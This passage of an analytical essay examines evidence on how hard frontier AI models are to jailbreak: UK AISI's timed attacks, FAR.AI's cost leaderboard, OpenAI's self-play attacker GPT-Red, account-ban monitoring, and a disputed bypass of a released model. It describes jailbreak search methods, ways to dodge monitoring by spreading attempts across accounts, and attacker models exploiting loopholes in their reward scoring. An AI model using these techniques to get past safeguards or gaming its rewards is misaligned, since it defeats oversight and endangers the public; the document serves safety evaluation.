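Luck could explain part of these differences if each time comes from a single attack. Suppose that two models are equally hard to break, and that an expert finds jailbreaks in both at the same constant average rate. The chance that one particular model takes at least k times as long as the other is

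1/(1 + k)

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | k | Chance if equally hard to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biology | 10 minutes | 7 hours | 42 | 2.3% |
| One model, biology and other categories | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 | 3.2% |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 | 9.1% |

On these assumptions, luck is unlikely to explain the differences between release dates and between categories, but it could explain the difference between developers. Luck is more likely to produce such differences if UK AISI picked pairs that showed a strong contrast. UK AISI says that progress can look rapid or very slow depending on which systems and types of misuse one measures.

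Safeguards vary in strength between categories of misuse because a developer may build a monitor for only one category and rely on refusal training for the rest. Topics with few harmless uses are also easier to block without annoying honest customers. UK AISI found that even within a protected category, models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. Davies says this unevenness is why a model can look very robust in its developer's safety report while people online quickly get it to write something toxic.

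Developers' choices about what to block may well explain why some categories take only ten minutes to break. They don't explain the biology results well, because developers were trying hard to block those requests. More investment made the flaws much harder to find, but UK AISI's experts still found a universal jailbreak in both of the models they timed.

The trends report calls an attack "universal" if it works across a range of malicious requests to one model. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary UK AISI published alongside it, refers instead to a range of request categories. The timed attacks targeted only biological misuse, so they may be universal only in the first, narrower sense. The timings also depend on how often the model complied. UK AISI warns that the compliance rate may not indicate the risk, since it doesn't measure whether the information was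 accurate or whether a novice could have used it.

### GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and the newest models

In 2026 UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. Its experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including those in which the model acted as an agent over many turns (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). The jailbreak took six hours to develop (The Decoder, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version than the one OpenAI went on to run. A configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking how well the final version held up.

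The seven-hour and six-hour tests concerned different kinds of misuse, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards got weaker. Cyber requests are harder to block because so many of them are legitimate. If anything, the six-hour result suggests that OpenAI's cyber safeguards had become much better than those Davies's team could get past in ten minutes.

UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, reporting its jailbreaks to OpenAI and attacking again after OpenAI improved the safeguards. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round. OpenAI acknowledges that these often took only hours to develop and that some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them. The jailbreaks also did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks.

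By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak that UK AISI reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. A single jailbreak could be an isolated mistake, but new ones after every round of repairs suggest that the repairs were closing individual gaps in a larger set.

The testers had advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks. OpenAI gave UK AISI the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' labels as they were produced. The testers could therefore work on one layer at a time, which is much harder for an outsider who sees only an answer, a refusal or an interrupted response. For earlier tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI had provided models with some guardrails removed and had switched off certain mitigations and enforcement so that UK AISI could examine parts of the system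 separately.

There are good reasons to give testers this much access. The institute has few experts and many models to test, and a criminal with months to spare might eventually work out what OpenAI told UK AISI on the first day. A safeguard that fails once an attacker knows its rules also depends on secrecy, the kind of assumption Yudkowsky wanted designers to avoid. But the access makes the hours hard to interpret, because an equally skilled outsider would probably have needed longer to break GPT-5.6, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how much longer.

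It is unclear whether UK AISI's record of breaking every system it tests extends to Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model. As of 26 October 2026, its blog had no post about testing the safeguards of any of the three. Its September post on Astra concerned cyber-attacks that the model carried out in simulations without authorization, which is a different problem from a user jailbreaking it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites internal and external jailbreak testing of Astra but gives no result from UK AISI.

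The absence of a post shows very little. Until the trends report, UK AISI shared its results mainly with governments and AI companies, so it may have tested the three newer models without announcing what it found. The unbroken record is established up to GPT-5.6 and is not evidence that the institute has broken the newer models, or that it has tried and failed.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

UK AISI's trends report leaves most of its models unnamed, so readers can't use it to compare companies. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues ran the same attacks on named models from four companies in July 2026 and estimated what each success cost.

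FAR.AI began with 67 building blocks, most of which it adapted from public jailbreak techniques. These combine in more than 100 million ways. Software picked 1,000 combinations largely at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyber-attacks.

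Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI used three stages. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least half of another 24. FAR.AI tested the combinations that passed both stages on all 72 requests in that domain. It called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them, so one that worked only on requests about explosives would still qualify.

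| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Expertise raised the share of combinations that worked on the two weaker models, from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer had not tailored the combinations to either model, so a determined attacker could probably do better. But the expert's attacks succeeded mostly in the same domains as the random ones, which suggests that experience helped more with exploiting known weaknesses than with finding new kinds.

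Biology was again the best-defended area. The random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models, including the two that failed often elsewhere. Ten of the red-teamer's combinations worked for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3, but none did on Grok 4.5. This fits UK AISI's finding that companies have put the most effort into biology. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, which shows that a company can improve its safeguards in one domain without improving them in others.

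The 75% threshold is stricter than it looks because the automated grader undercounts successes. Timm and colleagues compared its grades with human judgments on 600 answers and found that it missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those rates applied equally to every technique, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%, and one that worked on 80% would have failed the test. The error affects all the models, so it is unlikely to explain the large difference between Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, but a result of "none found" does not rule out jailbreaks that an attacker would consider quite reliable.

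### Why the highest costs are lower bounds

The $58 and $278 figures are averages that FAR.AI calculated by dividing what it spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An average can't be calculated this way if the search finds no universal jailbreaks.

For those cases, Timm and colleagues used a more elaborate model of an attacker who tests one combination after another and stops at the first universal jailbreak. Leaving aside a correction for near-duplicates, the expected cost is

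cost = (cost of testing one combination) × (number of combinations) / (expected number of universal jailbreaks among them)

As with the bounties, a search that finds nothing sets a 95% upper limit of about 3 on the expected number. Timm and colleagues therefore put 3 in the formula, which gives the lowest average cost reasonably compatible with an empty search. The real cost of this method could be much higher, and would be infinite if none of the combinations worked.

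The $14,200 is thus already a 95% limit, not the amount FAR.AI spent. Treating it as the amount spent gives a lower limit of $4,700, which is too low.

FAR.AI still overstates its result slightly when it says it is 95% confident that, if a jailbreak exists, an attacker will have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. That figure applies to the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. If the average were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed before spending $1,500. FAR.AI reports the same limit wherever it found nothing, including for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. The limit reflects how far FAR.AI searched, so it doesn't show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally strong.

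The more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to this way of searching. FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks because running them on so many combinations would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The exclusion matters little for Grok 4.5, which fixed attacks broke easily, but a great deal for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes an adaptive attack in which government testers built a system that started from a weak jailbreak and refined it automatically until it was universal.

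Independent testers got different results on OpenAI's models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, whereas UK AISI found them in both, often within hours. At $300 an hour, $14,200 would pay for about 47 hours of an expert's time. UK AISI's experts often needed far less time, although the price doesn't include the years they had spent learning to jailbreak models.

The two sets of results are compatible. UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 before launch with inside information about its safeguards, while FAR.AI tested it after launch, when OpenAI had fixed the reported jailbreaks. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from adaptation, access or those fixes. But UK AISI's results suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol may have had universal jailbreaks that testers could find on a modest budget, though a reader who saw only the leaderboard might conclude otherwise.

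FAR.AI rightly presents its test as a minimum standard, since passing shows only that a model can resist common attacks that don't adapt. A model that fails lets in attackers whom other companies already keep out with publicly described methods.

### What hours and dollars leave out

Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the team as well as the model. UK AISI has been attacking safeguards for years and develops more sophisticated methods whenever developers improve their defences. Six hours of its work in 2026 is therefore probably a harder test than six hours in 2024, so safeguards could have improved even if the attack time stayed the same.

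FAR.AI's dollar figures avoid some of this problem because anyone with the same software could repeat the search. The figures include what the attacker pays the AI company for each attempt, but not the work of building the software or the red-teamer's time. FAR.AI says the figures should be read as a comparison between models, not as the price an attacker without its tools would pay.

The cost also depends on whether the attacker tries each combination on a few requests before testing it fully. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal chemistry jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would cost $102 with this step and $719 without it. For a cyber-attack jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimates are $581 and about $6,200. Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro the next cheapest under every assumption FAR.AI tried, so the ranking deserves much more confidence than any single estimate.

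Neither measure includes the risk of getting caught, which could deter criminals considerably, especially from a cyber-attack that takes hundreds of exchanges with the model.

Sharing lowers the cost. Suppose that it takes H hours to discover a jailbreak and h hours to use it once somebody has explained how. If N people use it, the average time per person is

H/N + h

If an attack takes seven hours to find (H) and ten minutes to reuse (h), a lone attacker needs a little over seven hours, but a group of 100 who share it need an average of about 14 minutes each. An attack that 100 people know about is harder to keep secret, and a developer can limit the damage by finding and fixing the flaw quickly, although the developer of an open model can't respond at all. The discovery time is therefore a poor measure of the danger unless one also knows how quickly the attack spreads and how quickly the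 developer responds.

Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker stopped by one model can look for another that will help. If any of the four models on the leaderboard would do, a universal jailbreak costs about $58, no matter how hard Claude Fable 5 is to break. Strong safeguards on one model protect the public only against people who need something weaker models can't provide.

This evidence is fairly strong support for the second claim of the adversarial premise, that an affordable search finds the flaws. A state or a large criminal group could easily fund a few hours of expert work, even if an outsider needs several times as long as UK AISI did. The best biology safeguards may already make the search too difficult for a novice working alone, unless someone shares an attack.

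UK AISI makes a more modest case for safeguards. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so dangerous abilities eventually reach models with weak safeguards. Strong safeguards on the most capable models delay this and give governments and companies time to prepare. The trends report cites outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025, which gives a rough idea of how long the delay might last.

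## Automated search for jailbreaks

A person attacking a model works slowly, gets tired and runs out of ideas. In one of the bounties on Anthropic's classifiers, participants made about 114 attempts an hour, so 1,000 attempts took one person roughly nine hours. Software can run many attempts at once and keep going for weeks. It can also adjust its attempts based on earlier results, which FAR.AI's random search did not do.

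Developers run automated jailbreak searches against their own models. Counting successful attacks is a poor way to judge these searches, because 10,000 variants of one trick may all exploit the same flaw. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods usually produced attacks that were varied or effective, but not both.

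### 700,000 GPU hours

OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, counted as hours on an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, or the equivalent on other hardware. A single A100 would take about 80 years to do the same work. At a rental price of $1.50 an hour, the search would have cost about $1 million, more than 70 times FAR.AI's lower limit of $14,200 on the average cost of a universal jailbreak.

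OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that the model carries out as an agent. With the safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak therefore barely reduced the model's abilities, unlike the attacks on Claude Opus 4 that sharply reduced its accuracy. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0%.

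The safeguards stopped about 88% of the tasks that the jailbreak would otherwise have completed. But a task can involve hundreds of exchanges, which gives the safeguards many chances to stop it. Suppose a task takes 200 exchanges, each with the same independent chance of being blocked. To finish 10 out of every 83 tasks, the jailbreak would have to get through each exchange about 98.9% of the time. Real blocks probably cluster around the most dangerous steps, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, the calculation suggests that much of the protection came from the length of the tasks, and that the same jailbreak might have worked far more often on a short one.

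OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the success rate of this attack fell to 0%. This is good evidence that the repair worked against that attack, but not much evidence that it works against others. UK AISI's jailbreaks of the same model show that even a very large search can miss flaws that others find, although the institute had inside information and may also have used automated tools. OpenAI plans to keep its automated search running while the model is in use.

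### Training a model to attack

A developer can create an automated attacker with little effort by instructing an existing model to attack another one. OpenAI instead trained a model for the job. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model learned through self-play reinforcement learning, in which an attacker and a defender improve by competing. The attacker earns a reward when it makes the defender fail, and the defender earns one when it resists the attack and still completes its original task. Without the task requirement, the defender could learn to refuse everything.

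Academic researchers had already tried the idea. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one model alternate between attacker and defender, because an attacker that trains against an unchanging defender learns attacks that soon become obsolete. OpenAI trained GPT-Red on a much larger scale, starting from a copy of GPT-5.5 and using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of its recent commercial models.

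In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore used many defenders, including some highly resistant to different kinds of attack, so that the attacker had to find each one's particular weaknesses. In one test, the researchers took successful attacks on each of nine models and replayed them on the other eight. The attacks did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to its target.

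Wallace and colleagues also measured how much feedback helps an attacker. They compared independent attempts with the same number of attempts in which the attacker could revise each prompt based on the defender's earlier responses. The attacker succeeded more often with feedback, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts. A fixed set of test prompts, however large, therefore understates what an automated attacker can do when it can use feedback.

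GPT-Red is best at prompt injection, both indirect (hidden in a web page or an email) and direct (a user tries to override the developer's instructions). Its training also covered jailbreaks on subjects such as biological and cyber risks, but Wallace and colleagues say it was trained less on these and on attacks spread over several messages. We therefore can't infer from its success rates at prompt injection how easily a similar program would get a model to help with a weapon.

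OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red's objectives were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to have the agent order something worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and to cancel another customer's order. It practised on a simulation and then achieved all three against the real agent.

### How GPT-Red compares with people

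OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the GPT-Red model succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The scenarios came from Gray Swan's contest in late 2025, and OpenAI ran them on its own copy of the contest with GPT-5.1 as the target.

The gap between GPT-Red and the human contestants is large, but they may not have had the same number of tries. The paper describes these results as average attack success rates. It also reports that GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing it first. The 13% therefore seems to be the success rate of individual human attacks, not the share of scenarios that at least one contestant broke. GPT-Red could test and revise its attack before submitting it. At 13% per attempt, 13 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 84% of the time.

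GPT-Red also did better than GPT-5.5 when both could test the same number of attacks, so extra attempts can't explain all of its lead. In another experiment, both models tried to make a coding agent leak private data in ten scenarios that were new to GPT-Red. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. GPT-Red's training had evidently taught it something about how to search for attacks.

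Human attackers outperformed automated search in a different comparison. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive algorithms and human attackers. On a selected subset, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time.

A group's collective success rate can be much higher than its members' average. Suppose that 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of breaking a defence. Their average success rate is 5%, but the chance that at least one of them succeeds is over 99%. A developer should care more about the collective rate, since one person with a working attack can share it. The average is more useful for deciding whether to hire another tester or buy more computing time.

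Wallace and colleagues warn that their result does not show that GPT-Red is better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not try. The contest scenarios do not show this advantage, because somebody had already chosen the target, the place where the attack would appear and the harmful action, so GPT-Red only had to write the attack. It therefore makes sense for developers to use software to try vast numbers of variations and people to look for possibilities that nobody has put into the software.

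### What training against GPT-Red changed

OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 and continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on the earlier and later models.

| Attacks | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| A class of direct injection that an early GPT-Red discovered | GPT-5.1: 94.8% | GPT-5.6: 4.1% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.05% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.01% |
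| GPT-Red's indirect injections | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's indirect injections, 15 attempts per scenario | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |

Most of these large improvements are against the attacker that helped train the models. OpenAI found that failures against GPT-Red's indirect injections fell 18-fold from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its own 2026 contests. If we treat the 15 attempts as independent, its results imply that the failure rate per attempt fell from about 2.1% to 0.6%, or about 3.5-fold. The tests differ in other ways, so the choice of attacker may not explain the whole difference. Still, a company that reports only how well its model resists its own attacker will probably make the model look more secure than it is.

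OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.6 had learned more than a list of GPT-Red's attacks. It trained the model on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept some sets of tasks out of training, including all those involving coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test, so the training clearly carried over to unfamiliar cases, but only partly.

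GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection that people wrote for the 2025 contest, according to results in which a person corrected one grading error. This is encouraging, but the writers had never seen GPT-5.6 and could not adjust their attacks to its answers.

GPT-5.6 Sol resisted ordinary jailbreaks only about as well as GPT-5.5, so there is little sign that the training helped with them. The rate of safe answers to the most severe biology requests fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The large improvement there came with Astra and its new training methods. Automated search seems to strengthen a model mainly against the kinds of attack it looks for, so someone still has to choose which kinds to search for.

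Wallace and colleagues hope for a "flywheel", in which each more robust model helps train a stronger attacker, which then helps train the next model. Their experiments offer some support for this. Later versions of the attacker were generally better at breaking every version of the defender, and defenders that trained against an improving attacker became more robust than those that trained against a fixed one. OpenAI says this training did not affect the models' normal capabilities. The company keeps GPT-Red to itself, but anyone with enough computing power can use the same general method, and searching first helps a defender only if it finds the flaws that others would find.

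### Repeated attempts and bans

If each attempt independently has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 attempts will succeed at least once about 63% of the time. By the same formula, an attacker would need about 18 attempts for an even chance of success against GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on 3.77% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, and about 330 against Astra, which fails on 0.21%. The extra attempts would be a lot of work for someone typing by hand, but a program could make them easily.

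Now suppose that the developer watches for failed attempts, and that each one carries a chance b of getting the account banned. Every attempt then has three possible outcomes: it succeeds, it fails and leads to a ban, or it fails and the attacker tries again. The attacker continues until one of the first two happens, so the chance of ever succeeding on that account is

p / (p + (1 − p)b)

With p at 0.1% and b at 1%, this is 0.001 / 0.01099, or about 9%. The model is as easy to fool as before, but a 1% chance of a ban has cut the attacker's chance of success from 63% in 1,000 attempts to 9% over the life of the account. On average, the account lasts for only 91 attempts.

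| Chance of a ban after each failure | Chance of success on one account | Average number of accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 2 |
| 1% | 9% | 11 |
| 10% | 1% | 101 |

The last column shows the weakness of this defence. An attacker who can open new accounts still needs 1,000 attempts on average, and bans only force him to spread them across accounts. If each attempt carries a 1% chance of a ban, ten accounts would give him about a 61% chance of success, and 25 would give him about 91%. Monitoring therefore makes accounts, rather than attempts, the attacker's main constraint. A program can easily make many attempts, but each new account may require a payment card, a phone number or proof of identity.

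A developer can do better by recognizing that several accounts belong to the same attacker. If it could ban them together, opening more accounts wouldn't help him, and his chance would go back to about 9%. In its plans for Astra, OpenAI considers attackers who make repeated attempts or who divide a harmful project into innocent-looking steps across several accounts. It has also extended its monitoring of users it considers high-risk to cover more than one conversation at a time.

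UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported in February 2026 that an automated attack had defeated leading classifiers in tests on accounts exempt from bans. The institute recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many exchanges instead of judging each one alone. This advice makes sense because an attack that must fail hundreds of times before it succeeds is much easier to detect than a single message.

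The calculation assumes that the chance of success stays the same, but an attacker who learns from failures will improve. If he raises p from 0.1% to 1%, his chance on one account goes from 9% to about 50%. He can also practise where the developer isn't watching. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the vending machine before it approached the real one, so the real machine's operator would have seen few of its failures. A criminal could practise on an open model, which has no accounts to ban, although an attack that works there may fail on a better-defended system.

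Raising the chance of a ban until attackers give up would also get some honest users banned. If each blocked request has a 1% chance of leading to a ban, an honest security researcher who triggers 50 false alarms has about a 39% chance of losing the account. OpenAI admits that account enforcement is "a coarse tool" and that its systems may flag some valuable defensive work. It can invite such users to apply for trusted access instead of banning them.

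### Search with an assigned target

Automated red-teaming strengthens the second claim of the adversarial premise, that an affordable search finds the flaws, because it shows that optimization can do much of the work that once required a talented person. A safeguard that is adequate only because few people have the skill or patience to break it will become less adequate as automated search gets cheaper. Better monitoring could offset some of this change by making failed attempts risky for the attacker, even when computation is cheap.

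The evidence for the third claim, about a model's own optimization, is much weaker. GPT-Red attacked other models from the outside, as a human red-teamer would, because OpenAI gave it that task and rewarded it for succeeding. A model doing an ordinary job has no such assignment. It might run into a restriction while pursuing its goal, or training might weaken its safeguards without anyone attacking them, but GPT-Red's success rates don't measure how often either would happen.

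One detail of the training comes closer to the third claim. The attackers sometimes exploited ambiguities in OpenAI's scoring rules to earn a reward without finding the kind of failure the researchers wanted, and OpenAI had to add checks that rejected invalid attacks. Nobody told the attackers to look for flaws in the scoring, but the training rewarded them for exploiting the ones they found. However, their task was to break things, so they had more reason to probe for loopholes than a model that books flights or repairs software. Their behaviour shows what a search for loopholes can find, but leaves open whether a model with an ordinary job would start one.

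## Jailbreaks of systems in public use and how serious they were

When red-teamers find a jailbreak, they usually report it to the developer, which fixes the flaw and keeps selling the model. In June 2026, a report about Claude Fable 5 reached the US government, and Anthropic switched the model off three days after launch. Much of the later argument was about how serious the jailbreak was, or whether it was a jailbreak.

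### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Within days, people claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. One of them was a popular jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* Anthropic disputed the claims it had seen, saying the model's answers were either harmless or minor and did not depend on Mythos-level ability.

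Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models, then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon took its concerns to senior officials on 11 June, according to a Politico report cited in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*. One of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

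Anthropic received the export-control directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models and gave no details of the security concern. Accounts of the preceding hours conflict. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A source familiar with the company's position told Fortune that Anthropic got 90 minutes, with no earlier warning of a threat to national security. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5 e Fable 5*, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the administration, said the government had asked for a fix and Anthropic had done nothing.

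The administration reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too (CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). This is close to the second claim of the adversarial premise, that a feasible search finds the flaws. The reasoning about the search is hard to fault, because Amazon raised its concerns two days after launch, and thousands of hours of earlier testing had not prevented the bypass. But it leaves out how much an adversary would gain from the flaw.

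In reply, Anthropic questioned how much capability the jailbreak added. In its own tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new one.

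Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, the new classifier also rejected more harmless programming requests.

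### Was it a jailbreak?

Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounties. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked Fable 5 to review it all for security problems. Fable 5 refused. They then asked it to fix the code, which it did, and they took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs.

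Moussouris denies that this was a bypass, because finding, fixing and testing is what defenders do every day. Kahn (2026) reported her view slightly differently in Fortune, writing that she considered the jailbreak easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. Anthropic called the jailbreak a minor bypass that reached only into the safety margin.

These descriptions are compatible. Fable 5 gave help that its safeguards were meant to prevent, so by the usual definition this was a jailbreak. But Anthropic had chosen to block much more than it thought dangerous, so output that got past the classifier was not necessarily dangerous. The output is also hard to classify because a script that checks whether a repair works may have to trigger the original flaw, and an attacker could learn from the same script how to exploit unrepaired software.

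Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were available elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the technique could produce nothing worse. Anthropic had described the vulnerabilities it saw demonstrated as relatively simple, and an easy test does not distinguish a strong model from a weak one. Testing whether the technique unlocked Fable 5's special abilities would require code with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but its public account does not describe a test of this kind.

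### What outsiders confirmed

Moussouris's account confirms from outside Anthropic what the technique was, although Anthropic picked her to read the report. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, along with more than a hundred security experts, according to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*. The signers agreed with Anthropic that other models could reproduce the findings. They know these models well from their daily work, but Moussouris says that her colleagues had not read the report, so the letter does not replicate Anthropic's tests.

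The figure of over 99% comes from Anthropic alone. Resilient Cyber states that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, independently verified it, but Anthropic says only that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Even if the figure is exactly right, it applies to one technique and is weak evidence about variations on it.

FAR.AI looked for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 and did not find one. This is independent evidence of the safeguards' strength, but the result dates from July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so it can't confirm how strong the safeguards were at launch.

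The most alarming claim, that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's method, has the least support. Semafor reported that the government suspected this, but the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised it with the company, and that the company blocks access from inside China. The block doesn't rule out such use, since Chinese state-sponsored hackers had managed to use Claude the year before.

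### Rating severity

Anthropic and the government had no common scale for describing the jailbreak. In July Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, and the Frontier Model Forum later published version 1.0 of its own framework. The two are very similar, and each uses four axes.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
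| What an attacker gains over existing tools | Capability gain: 4 for expert-level output with severe consequences | Capability gain: 3 for abilities like those of a model without safeguards |
| How many tasks or targets the technique works on | Breadth of capability gain: 0 for a single vulnerability | Capability scope: 3 for two unrelated kinds of cyber-attack |
| How little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Ease of weaponization: higher if the user needs less skill with language models | Ease of deployment: 3 if a novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
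| How easily an attacker can get the technique | Discoverability: full score if it is already public | Ease of discovery: 0 if it takes great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure |

On Anthropic's scale, assessors add the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. They may raise the result, for example if no quick repair is possible, but not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, and a database attack copied from common tutorials gets CJS-0.

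The Forum combines the first two axes into a severity rating and the other two into a likelihood rating. According to Tom's Hardware, it asked for comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

Capability gain matters most in both systems. If it is zero on Anthropic's scale, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. The company illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have given the attacker a large capability gain. A jailbreak that produced the same answer today would give none, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

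This is a sensible way to measure the harm that one jailbreak adds. Because the severity score depends on what attackers already have, it needs a date, and a jailbreak can become less severe even if nobody fixes it. Assessors can also get the score wrong initially if they don't know what attackers have.

Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's technique would score zero for capability gain and so be rated CJS-0. The scale builds in Anthropic's side of the June dispute. That doesn't make it wrong, but Resilient Cyber is right to compare it to software vendors rating their own vulnerabilities, and to suggest that an independent body should run any common standard.

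The choice of baseline can also hide a shared problem. Suppose two companies release equally capable models on the same day, and each model has a jailbreak that unlocks an attack no older tool can perform. If assessors treat the other company's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both jailbreaks score zero, even though fixing both would remove the danger. Every company could then be held only to the standard of the weakest safeguards in the industry.

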